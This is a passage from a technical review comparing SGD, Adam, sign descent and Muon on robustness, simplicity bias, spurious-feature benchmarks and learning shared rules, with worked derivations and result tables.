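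Ma and colleagues propose an explanation based on the frequencies in an image. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, ranging from constant brightness to fine checkerboard patterns. In natural images, the low-frequency waves carry most of the energy. When they removed more than half of the waves from the training images, either the highest-frequency or the weakest ones, the trained networks still did almost as well on the original test images, so the removed waves were largely irrelevant to the label.

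Training therefore does little to constrain how a network responds to these frequencies. To test whether the response depends on the optimiser, Ma and colleagues divided the waves into ten bands and added the same amount of noise to one band at a time. Noise in the slowest band harmed all the networks about equally. As the bands got faster, noise soon stopped affecting the SGD networks but often still harmed the Adam and RMSProp ones. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were especially vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper-middle bands.

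A linear model makes the difference exact. Let $\tilde w_i$ be the model's weight on frequency $i$, and suppose that some frequencies never occur in the data. A model that fits perfectly has the right weights on all the others, but its weights on the absent frequencies can take any value. Now add a perturbation $\Delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the input. The prediction changes by $w \cdot \Delta$, which is largest when $\Delta$ points along $w$ and then equals $\varepsilon\|w\|$. With half the squared error as the loss, the worst-case loss is

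$$\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(w) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\|w\|^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{present}} \tilde w_i^2 + \sum_{j\ \text{absent}} \tilde w_j^2\Big).$$

All perfect fits share the first sum, so only the weights on absent frequencies distinguish them. The safest value for those weights is zero.

Under GD, the weight on an absent frequency keeps its starting value, as in linear regression.

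Sign descent can change that weight, because it takes the sign for each pixel and each pixel mixes several frequencies. Consider images of three pixels. Apart from scaling, the three waves are $(1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$. Suppose the data contain only the first two and the gradient for the pixel weights is

$$(3, 1, -1) = 1 \cdot (1, 1, 1) + 2 \cdot (1, 0, -1).$$

The product of this gradient with the third wave is $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$, so a GD step does not change the weight on that wave. The signs of the gradient are $(1, 1, -1)$, and their product with the third wave is $1 - 2 - 1 = -2$, so a sign-descent step does change it. Sign descent has again left the span of the training inputs. No training example contains the third wave, so the resulting weight causes no training error for later steps to correct.

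Ma and colleagues trained such a three-frequency model with true weights of 5, 10 and 0 and a starting weight of 0.02 on the absent frequency. Sign descent and GD both brought the ordinary loss close to zero, but the worst-case loss was 14.6% higher for sign descent. The formula above implies that sign descent ended with a weight of about 4.3 on the absent frequency. Adam and RMSProp also ended with a higher worst-case loss than GD.

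GD's advantage here depends on small starting weights. Large random ones would remain in the trained model, and their total effect grows with the number of absent frequencies. The analysis of sign descent covers only three frequencies, and a 14.6% difference in worst-case loss is small compared with the gaps in the network experiments.

For deep networks, Ma and colleagues replaced the length of the weight vector with an upper bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. They calculated this bound by multiplying the corresponding bounds for the individual layers. It was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets, as the explanation predicts. But the bound is loose and does not track the size of the effect well. On CIFAR-100, it was only 3 to 4% lower for SGD than for the other two optimisers, although SGD's accuracy on altered images was 8 to 10 points higher.

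### Whether these tests measure extrapolation

Most of these shifts do not take a network outside the range of its training data in the everyday sense. A painting, for example, has the same range of pixel values as a photograph. In CivilComments, where momentum had its largest lead, the test group is a subpopulation of the kind of comments used in training, so the shift is a change in proportions. In RotatedMNIST, where Adam did better than momentum, the experimental protocol of Naganuma and colleagues gives a test angle of 30 degrees and training angles that include 15 and 45, so the task was to interpolate between angles. (A comparison in their appendix lists the test angle as 0 degrees instead, which would lie at the edge of the range.)

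Noisy images are closer to extrapolation in one respect, because noise adds components in directions that hardly occur in the training data, where linear models that fit the data exactly can disagree. But the perturbations are small, whereas the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks concerns inputs far from the data. Neither study measured whether networks trained with SGD or Adam extrapolate a function better beyond the training range.

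The studies also compared only some of the factors that affect accuracy under shift. A follow-up on pre-trained networks, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma et al., 2025), found that larger models and larger pre-training datasets improve this accuracy. Neither earlier study included Muon, whose robustness Ruan and colleagues later compared with Adam's.

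### The best optimiser depends on the architecture

Convolutional networks account for nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and architecture in the study by Naganuma and colleagues, and for nearly all the experiments of Ma and colleagues. SGD has long done well on such networks even without distribution shift, while Adam usually does better on transformers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Anon*, treat this as a question of degree. Let $\psi(g)$ be the number by which an optimiser divides its step, given the past gradients $g$. They define the optimiser's adaptivity as

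$$A = \frac{d}{dk} \ln \psi(k g)\Big|_{k=1},$$

which means that making all gradients 1% larger makes the divisor about $A$% larger. SGD has an adaptivity of 0 and Adam of about 1. Their optimiser, Anon, has a setting $\gamma$ that can give it any adaptivity, including values below 0 and above 1.

For two weights with steady gradients of 4 and 1, the ratio of the steps is $4^{1-\gamma}$. SGD's ratio is 4 to 1 and Adam's is 1 to 1. At $\gamma = -0.5$ the ratio is 8 to 1, so the weight with the larger gradient gains a bigger lead than under SGD. At $\gamma = 1.5$ it is 1 to 2, so the weight with the smaller gradient takes the larger step.

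Zhang and colleagues report that classical convolutional networks do best with negative adaptivity and transformers with adaptivity of 1 or more. They suggest that negative adaptivity helps a network leave sharp minima by taking larger steps where gradients are large. These results concern ordinary task performance, but they imply that a benchmark of mainly convolutional networks will tend to favour SGD even before any distribution shift.

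Comparing networks with equal validation accuracy, as Naganuma and colleagues did, removes part of this advantage, but it can't show whether the remaining gap would be the same in another architecture. On PACS, momentum's lead over Adam was 3.1 points with a convolutional network and 0.2 with a vision transformer. Yet the largest lead in the study, on CivilComments, was with DistilBERT, which is also a transformer. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT from pre-trained weights, so this result may not apply to transformers trained from scratch.

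## Simplicity bias and the 2025 case for Adam

SGD mostly did better than Adam under distribution shift in the large comparisons of 2022 and 2023. In 2025, Vasudeva and colleagues argued that Adam does better when the data contain a misleading shortcut, because networks trained with Adam depend on the shortcut less. Their argument starts from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple patterns first and sometimes only those.

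### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each feature alone is enough to predict the label, but some features are simpler than others. In one dataset, each input has 50 features. The simplest feature separates the classes with one threshold at zero, with positive examples above it and negative ones below. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

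Replacing some of a test input's features with values drawn without regard to its label showed which features a trained network used. Replacing the simple feature reduced the network's ranking of examples to chance (0.50, where 1 is perfect). Replacing all 49 banded features left the score at 1.00. The networks could have learned the banded features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the training data. Image classifiers behaved the same way on pictures with a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. They used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

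Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for GD on small batches and a network with one hidden layer. In their data, the first coordinate equals the label. The second is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, equally often, for positive ones. It averages zero over the positive examples, so its early effects on a hidden unit nearly cancel, while those of the first coordinate add up. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the first coordinate are larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and the network makes almost no errors. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of the bias for such networks.

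Simplicity bias is harmful when the simplest feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A classifier that separates swans from bears by colour works on most photographs but misclassifies polar bears, and it does so confidently if it ignores shape entirely. The bias can reduce accuracy even without distribution shift. When Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, SGD networks still relied on it alone and scored about 95%, although they could have reached 100% by using the banded features.

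In these experiments, Adam resisted simplicity bias no better than SGD. Shah and colleagues trained networks with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, using four activation functions and two datasets. With the simplest feature replaced, all 24 combinations scored between 0.495 and 0.502, so every network depended completely on that feature.

### Three clusters and a bent boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues replaced the bands with Gaussian clusters. Negative examples scatter around one centre and positive examples around two, one above the other:

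$$(-\mu_3,\, 0), \qquad (\mu_1,\, \mu), \qquad (\mu_1,\, -\mu).$$

Half the examples are negative, and each of the two positive clusters holds a quarter. When all clusters have the same spread $\sigma$, the shape depends on the ratio $\omega = (\mu_1+\mu_3)/\mu$. With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\omega = 2$, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the positive clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3).

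The first coordinate alone classifies most examples correctly, but the best boundary also uses the second. It is the curve

$$\omega x_1 + x_2 = -\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1 + e^{-2\mu x_2/\sigma^2}}{2}\right),$$

which for small noise is close to $\omega x_1 + |x_2| = 0$, a line bent at the origin. Take the point (−0.05, 0.3). It is 0.28 from the nearest positive centre and 0.44 from the negative one, so the best rule labels it positive, while a vertical boundary at $x_1 = 0$ labels it negative.

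The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k\, \mathrm{relu}(w_k \cdot x).$$

The output weights $a_k$ are fixed at +1 or −1 (up to a common scale), and training changes only the $w_k$. For the proofs, the loss is simply $-y f(x)$. The negative gradient for unit $k$ is then

$$a_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, y\,x \;\text{ if } w_k \cdot x \ge 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 \,\big],$$

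an average over all possible data, which is called the population gradient. It doesn't depend on the other units, so each unit can be followed separately.

### Why GD straightens the boundary and sign descent bends it

The difference is easiest to see without noise, when every example sits at its cluster's centre. Consider a unit with $a_k = +1$ and very small starting weights that point up and to the left. It is active on the upper positive centre and the negative centre, so its first step is proportional to

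$$\tfrac14\,(0.225,\ 0.3) + \tfrac12\,(0.375,\ 0) = (0.244,\ 0.075).$$

GD keeps this ratio of about 3 to 1, so the unit points nearly to the right and is active on both positive centres. Their vertical contributions cancel, so all later steps are horizontal. Sign descent moves the unit by equal amounts in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1) and is inactive on the lower centre. Nothing then cancels the upper centre's vertical contribution, so every later step is also along (1, 1).

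GD still leaves some units tilted in this noise-free case, because a unit that starts out active on only one positive centre keeps pointing at that centre. The formulas that Vasudeva and colleagues derive for very wide networks imply that, when $\omega = 2$, about 15% of all units stay tilted under GD and about 30% under sign descent. Adam with momentum settings close to 1 also gives 30%.

Noise sharpens the contrast because it spreads the clusters across the line where a unit switches on. For $\sigma = 0.2$, a unit tilted at 45 degrees is active on about 40% of the lower cluster as well as nearly all of the upper one. The horizontal part of its population gradient is about twice the vertical part, so GD turns the unit towards the horizontal. At 20 degrees the ratio is 5 to 1, because the two positive clusters cancel more of each other's vertical effect. Under GD, all units end up pointing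 along (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$.

The vertical part of the gradient shrinks but keeps its sign, and sign descent uses only the sign. Units with $a_k = +1$ therefore settle along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on whether they started above or below the horizontal. For units with $a_k = -1$, the vertical step reverses each time the unit crosses the horizontal, so they zigzag and settle along (−1, 0). Adding up the units gives the boundary

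$$3x_1 + |x_2| = 0 ,$$

which is bent, though less sharply than the best one. It labels (−0.05, 0.3) positive, as the best rule does.

### The theorems and their limits

The theorems for noisy data assume unlimited data and training, two input coordinates, clusters of equal spread, fixed output weights, the loss $-yf(x)$ and $\omega$ of at least 2. The GD result also assumes infinitesimal steps and $\mu/\sigma$ of at least 0.8. The sign-descent result also assumes small starting weights and $\mu/\sigma$ between 0.8 and 1.5. For Adam with momentum, Vasudeva and colleagues prove a result only for the noise-free clusters.

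The GD theorem is missing a necessary upper limit on $\mu/\sigma$. With very little noise, some units stay tilted, much as they do with none. For example, at $\mu/\sigma = 10$ and $\omega = 2$, the vertical component of the population gradient for a unit at 45 degrees is about 1.2 times the horizontal component, so GD turns the unit away from the horizontal.

Another theorem says that the bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one. For equal spreads, it requires $\mu/\sigma$ to be at least $0.8\,\omega$, which is at least 1.6. The proof that sign descent finds the bent boundary only applies up to 1.5, so the two theorems never cover the same data. In this example, with $\mu/\sigma = 1.5$ and $\omega = 2$, direct calculation shows that the bent boundary still makes fewer errors, misclassifying 5.7% of examples compared with 8.0% for the straight one.

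Margin theory could not have predicted the difference. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that in a separable version of the problem, the straight and bent classifiers both satisfy the KKT conditions for the Euclidean margin and for the maximum-coordinate margin. The two optimisers differ here because they move each unit along a different path from its small starting weights.

Experiments relaxed several assumptions. With 5,000 examples, 1,000 hidden units and the logistic loss, GD still gave a nearly straight boundary and Adam a bent one. Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher, and 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was less bent than with the full dataset, which fits Baek and colleagues' finding that small batches can weaken Adam's bias.

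The result also depends on the coordinates. If the three clusters are rotated by 45 degrees, a gradient that was (2, 1) becomes about (0.7, 2.1). Both entries are positive, so sign descent moves along (1, 1), which was the horizontal direction before the rotation. In the example with $\sigma = 0.2$, the gradient is always within 45 degrees of that direction, so sign descent now ends with a straight boundary, like GD. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated their synthetic data by default, which may be why Adam did not help there. Another possible reason is that their bands were harder to learn than two clusters. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

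### Experiments with spurious features

The simplest image experiment used pictures of handwritten digits with a coloured patch in one corner. Zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos had a green one. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to the same low training loss with SGD and with Adam, then swapped the colours. The SGD network classified 66.6% of the altered images correctly, and the Adam network 86%. The SGD network also matched a linear classifier's predictions on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, so its decision boundary was probably simpler.

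They next returned to the stacked images of digits and vehicles. The digit now matched the label in only 95% of training images, while the vehicle always matched it. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, from random weights and measured accuracy on the worst of four groups, one for each combination of digit and vehicle. SGD scored 0.8% and Adam 14.2%. Both are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because in the hard groups the digit corresponds to the wrong label. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the scores rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. The SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about vehicles, but its output layer made little use of that information. With digits that matched the label 99% of the time, neither optimiser scored above 0.2% before retraining. The learning rates were fixed at 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam,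 so poor tuning could explain some of the difference.

The next four datasets are standard benchmarks:

- Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds.
- CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words often go with contradiction.
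- CivilComments, which Naganuma and colleagues also used, contains online comments whose toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups.

Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for the images and the language model BERT for the text. They used large batches (512 or 1,024 examples) with a search over learning rate, momentum and weight decay, then small batches (128 images or 32 texts) with less tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy, with Adam's lead in the worst group rounded to whole points.

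| Dataset | Batches | Average, SGD | Average, Adam | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Adam's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | large | 86.9 | 87.9 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 2 |
| CelebA | large | 93.7 | 90.9 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 10 |
| MultiNLI | large | 81.1 | 82.0 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 5 |
| CivilComments | large | 86.7 | 85.7 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 3 |
| Waterbirds | small | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 1 |
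| CelebA | small | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 1 |
| MultiNLI | small | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 | 67.2 | 13 |
| CivilComments | small | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 | 69.6 | 26 |

Adam leads in every row, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the set-up. The 26-point lead on CivilComments is poor evidence for richer features, since SGD's average score was also 11 points lower and its learning rate was fixed. With large batches and a proper hyperparameter search, the lead fell to 3 points. On CelebA, Adam led by 10 points, but its average score was 3 points lower and its worst-group score varied by about 8 points between runs. The 2-point lead on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs.

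With large batches, Adam did best when its momentum settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, were 0.5 or practically zero, compared with defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. Values near zero turn Adam into sign descent, so the benchmark results fit the theory better than the label "Adam" suggests. The results are also weaker evidence about networks trained with the default settings.

Vasudeva and colleagues used a final dataset, with 50-bit inputs, to follow both features during training. A complicated function of eight bits always determines the label, and one other bit matches the label 90% of the time. A small three-layer network reached 97.9% test accuracy with Adam and 89.6% with SGD, which is about what the single bit alone would give on data like the training set. Both networks learned the single bit early, but with Adam its influence soon faded as the network learned the eight-bit function. With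 SGD, the network learned some of that function but kept using the single bit. The starting weights also mattered, as PyTorch's default initialisation gave 95.6% for SGD and 97.3% for Adam.

### Why earlier comparisons favoured SGD

In Wilson and colleagues' construction, the dominant feature was the true one, and adaptive methods failed because they gave useless weaker features as much weight. In the three-cluster data, the weaker feature is useful, so giving it equal weight improves the predictions. Ma and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant image frequencies are closer to the first case. These results are compatible because the same mechanism is acting on different data.

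Dragutinović and colleagues varied this factor directly in an experiment with digits and a spurious pixel, and the better optimiser changed with the pixel's strength. No study here trains one set of networks with SGD and Adam and then tests them on both noise in irrelevant directions and a broken shortcut, so none isolates the effect of the type of shift.

Architecture cannot explain the whole reversal. SGD's earlier lead came mostly from convolutional networks, but Vasudeva and colleagues also used convolutional networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and the stacked images. Adam had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on all three.

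CivilComments is the hardest case to explain by differences in the data, because both studies used it. On the worst group, Naganuma and colleagues found momentum 17 points ahead of Adam, while Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam ahead by 3 or 26 points. The shortcut is much the same in both studies, and both fine-tuned a pre-trained transformer.

Model selection is a more likely cause. Naganuma and colleagues tuned and ranked their networks by ordinary validation accuracy, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels and favours settings that give up some average accuracy to help the worst group. It may also favour Adam slightly, because Adam has two momentum settings to search over and SGD has one. The batch sizes and search ranges also differed. Nobody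 has rerun either comparison with the other's selection rule, so it is unknown how much of the reversal is due to model selection.

The three clusters show how a richer boundary can be more accurate on the original data but less accurate after the data shift. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the bent boundary has an error of 5.7% and the straight one 8.0%. Suppose the negative examples in new data move up or down to $x_2 = \pm 0.6$, with their first coordinate unchanged. The straight boundary does not depend on $x_2$, so its error stays at 8.0%. With the bent boundary, a large $|x_2|$ counts towards the positive class, so the error rises to 13%.

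## Muon and learning a shared rule, 2025 to 2026

Muon spread to large models because it trains them with less computation. Soon after its release in late 2024, it stood out in a public speed contest for training small language models. According to *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025), many specialists were sceptical at first, partly because Muon is harder than Adam to split across many processors. In February 2025, a 16-billion-parameter language model trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments) matched AdamW's results with about 52% of the arithmetic operations. Ruan and colleagues note that by 2026 developers were using Muon for production models, including Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.

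Muon's speed comes from treating strong and weak directions equally. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that this can keep a network from finding a rule that its training cases share. Other researchers have found that the same property makes networks more robust and helps them learn rare classes.

### Learning components one at a time or all at once

The effect is easiest to calculate in a two-layer network with no activation function, which predicts $VUx$ for an input $x$. Suppose the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The singular value decomposition then splits the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into components. Each component links one input direction to one output direction and has a strength $s$. Training has to raise the network's strength $\sigma$ on each component from nearly zero to $s$.

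If the starting weights line up with the components, each component evolves separately. Let $u$ be its strength in the first layer and $v$ its strength in the second, so that $\sigma = uv$ and the loss is $\frac12 (s - uv)^2$. GD with very small steps follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s - uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s - uv).$$

From equal starting values, $u$ and $v$ stay equal, which gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma\,(s - \sigma), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{\sigma_0} - 1\right) e^{-2st}} .$$

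While $\sigma$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$. GD therefore needs time proportional to $1/s$ to learn a component, up to a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting value $\sigma_0$.

Spectral GD behaves differently. On this component, the first layer's gradient has strength $v(s - uv)$, and Spectral GD replaces every such strength by one. Both $u$ and $v$ then grow at the same constant rate until the component is complete:

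$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{dv}{dt} = 1, \qquad \sigma(t) = \min(t^2,\, s).$$

Every component grows along the same curve and finishes at time $\sqrt{s}$. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025).

Take two components with strengths 4 and 1 and a starting value of 0.0001. GD completes 99% of the stronger one by $t = 1.9$, when the weaker one has reached only 0.4% of its final strength. The weaker one reaches 99% at $t = 6.9$. In between, the loss stays almost flat for a while, because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient nearly vanishes although the loss can still fall. With Spectral GD, both components have strength 1 at $t = 1$. The weaker one is then complete and the stronger one is a quarter done, finishing at $t = 2$. So GD completes the stronger component first, and Spectral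 GD completes the weaker one first. (Only the order is comparable, since a unit of time means something different for each optimiser.)

Extra layers bring Spectral GD's finishing times closer together. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that with $L$ layers a component finishes at time $s^{1/L}$, so in a four-layer network the two components above would finish at $t = 1.41$ and $t = 1$.

With finite steps, Spectral GD also has trouble settling, because it gives a component a full-strength step even when the remaining error is tiny. In simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues, the finished components kept oscillating around their targets, even with momentum.

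Both optimisers end at the same function in this example because the data determine every component. The order in which they learn the components matters if training stops early or if several solutions fit the data. In the second case, what a network learns first can remove the errors that would have made it learn anything else.

### A digit and a spurious pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the first part of this account by training a small convolutional network for ten passes through a set of handwritten digit images. Each image also contained one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel, and on mismatched images, such as a 5 with the pixel that belongs to a 4, to see whether the digit's shape or the pixel dominated.

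The SGD network relied on the digit's shape for much longer than the Muon network did. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the shape more often than the pixel on mismatched images, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the shape more often when trained for ten times as long. Both networks had learned both features, since a linear classifier could read either one perfectly from the last hidden layer, but they weighted the features differently.

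Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking. With a faint pixel, the shape is the dominant feature, so SGD learns it first and does better on plain digits. With a bright pixel, SGD learns the pixel first, and Muon does better because it learns both features together. On the mismatched images, the ranking reversed in the same way when only 90% or 95% of training images contained the pixel. Adam could also do worse than SGD, contrary to what *The Rich and the Simple* would suggest for data with a shortcut.

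This comparison used the best accuracy each network reached at any point in training. An engineer would need test images without the pixel to know when to stop, so ordinary validation data would not reveal part of SGD's advantage.

### Pairings that never occurred

In the seven-channel task described at the beginning, the network trained with SGD handled the 35 unseen pairings, while the one trained with Spectral GD failed on most of them. A smaller version of the task shows how two networks can both reach zero training loss and still differ on unseen pairings.

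Suppose there are two input channels and two output channels, the correct output is 1 for every pairing, and training covers three of the four. The network's outputs form a table with a gap:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & ? \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the start of training, the errors form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62. From a small enough start, a two-layer network trained with GD grows the stronger component first. A table with a single component is one number per output channel multiplied by one number per input channel. The only such table that fits the three known entries has a 1 in the fourth place as well. Once the network has found it, the errors are zero and the gradient vanishes before the weaker component has had time to grow. The network gives the right output for a pairing it has never seen.

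Spectral GD gives both components equal strength, so it first changes the table in the direction

$$UV^\top = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right entry moves below zero, although no training example concerns it. With small steps and a small start aligned with the components, this entry remains the exact negative of the top-left entry throughout training, and the network ends at

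$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It fits all three training pairings and predicts −1 for the fourth.

The network in the full task is also linear. Each input channel has its own encoder into 64 hidden units, all channels share a 64 × 64 matrix, and each output channel has its own decoder. After training with SGD, the shared matrix had a rank of about 4, the minimum needed to map four numbers to four vectors. After training with Spectral GD, its effective rank was much higher, with many small singular values.

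On the seven-channel task, GD favours the shared solution because a component that serves all channels receives gradients from all 14 training pairings, while a component that serves one pairing receives gradients only from that pairing. Saxe and colleagues analysed a similar network in 2022 and found that GD learns a pathway faster when more pairings use it, so it learns the shared solution first. Spectral GD removes this advantage by making every component learn at the same speed. Which solution the network learns then depends on other things, such as the random starting weights.

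### A transformer and a missing skip

Dragutinović and colleagues next looked for the same failure in a transformer, whose attention layers contain several heads that each learn to combine information from different positions in a sequence. They first analysed a simplified linear attention layer that has to infer a linear function from examples in its input. GD learns one head at a time. The delay before it learns a head is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the inputs in the direction that head handles, so the delay is 16 times as long for a variance of 1 as for a variance of 4. Under Spectral GD, all heads grow together and, when the input contains many examples, finish at times proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. The same difference in variance then changes the time by a factor of only 1.6. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed two, GD activated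 two and Muon activated all 20.

The transformer experiment used the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. Each sequence started at a random number and repeated the same skip. With a skip of 3, a sequence starting at 1 runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then repeats. The network had two attention layers with two heads each and learned to predict the next number by minimising squared error. It was trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on −2. The training data therefore included the reverses of skips 1 and 3, but not the reverse of 2.

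The SGD network's loss on the unseen skip fell almost as low as its loss on skip 2, while the Muon network's stayed high. Dragutinović and colleagues show these losses only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with other studies. The SGD network's weights had low effective rank. It also relied more on one of its two heads, while the Muon network used both more evenly.

The test does not show which rule the SGD network learned. The network may compute the skip from the first two numbers, or it may copy the number from eight positions earlier. Copying gives the right answer for any skip from the ninth position on, because every sequence repeats after at most eight steps. Either would be a shared rule, though copying is much less like arithmetic.

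Changing the set-up left Muon's failure in place but often removed SGD's success:

| Change to the experiment | SGD on the unseen skip | Muon on the unseen skip |
|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | fails |
| −1 is the unseen skip instead of −2 | succeeds | fails |
| Three or four heads per layer | succeeds | fails |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | fails | fails |
| Layer normalisation added | fails | fails |
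| Ordinary hidden layers added after attention | fails | fails |
| Smaller heads (rank 8 or 4 instead of 12) | mostly fails | not run |

Adam and AdamW also failed in the original set-up. Muon did no better with more weight decay, a single head, or any of four schedules that introduced the skips gradually.

Adding any one of cross-entropy loss, normalisation or hidden layers between the attention layers was enough to remove SGD's advantage, and all three are standard in language models. The experiment therefore shows that SGD can lead a transformer to a shared rule where Muon does not, but it gives little reason to expect this in an ordinary language model. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are tiny, with each run taking minutes on one graphics processor, and that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD, because training becomes unstable. They defend their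 choice to hide part of the data artificially by saying that the text used to train language models may have similar gaps.

### Corrupted inputs and transfer to new tasks

Ruan and colleagues used larger networks and natural data, and reached a more favourable view of Muon. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-S, and two language models, GPT-2 with 124 million weights and GPT-2 Medium with 354 million. They gave each optimiser the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it does not train these models well.

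They tested robustness on photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and on text with typing errors. To test transfer, they kept the image networks fixed and trained a linear classifier for each new task. They fine-tuned the language models on collections of instructions, always using Adam. The table gives some of the results. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

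| Network and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images (accuracy, %) | 31.9 | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| ViT-S, corrupted images (accuracy, %) | 49.2 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-18, flower species (accuracy, %) | 84.8 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| ViT-S, flower species (accuracy, %) | 84.7 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| ResNet-18, car models (accuracy, %) | 52.5 | 49.2 | 53.0 |
| ViT-S, car models (accuracy, %) | 40.4 | 44.8 | 46.4 |
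| GPT-2, typing errors (perplexity) | not run | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, typing errors (perplexity) | not run | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| GPT-2, Alpaca instructions (perplexity) | not run | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Alpaca instructions (perplexity) | not run | 12.5 | 12.2 |

Muon comes first in every row, but its lead over the better of SGD and Adam is often small. On corrupted images, ResNet-18 trained with Muon beat the SGD version by only 0.3 points overall and did slightly worse on blur and digital distortions. The clearest gains are over SGD on the vision transformer and over Adam on the convolutional network, combinations in which the older optimiser is known to be weak.

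The results have another possible explanation. Muon learns faster, so after the same number of steps its networks may simply be better at the original task. Naganuma and colleagues controlled for this by comparing networks with similar accuracy on familiar data, but Ruan and colleagues did not. The transfer tests also let the new classifier learn from examples of the new task, so they measure whether a network has learned reusable features, not whether it can extrapolate to inputs for which it has no examples.

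Ruan and colleagues connect Muon's robustness to larger margins inside the network. They trained a linear readout on each layer and measured how far the right answer's score exceeded the highest competing score. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average gap was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. The margin theorems measure the margin relative to the size of the weights, but this gap is not adjusted that way, so a network can widen it by scaling up all its scores.

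They connect better transfer to effective rank. If the network's activations on many inputs form a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, its effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 4 and 1 give only 1.25, because the first direction accounts for most of the variation. Averaged over all layers, the effective rank in ViT-S was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. In GPT-2 it was 44% higher for Muon than for Adam (16.0 and 11.1). In GPT-2 Medium it was only 5% higher (29.7 and 28.3), though this comparison used one run for each optimiser.

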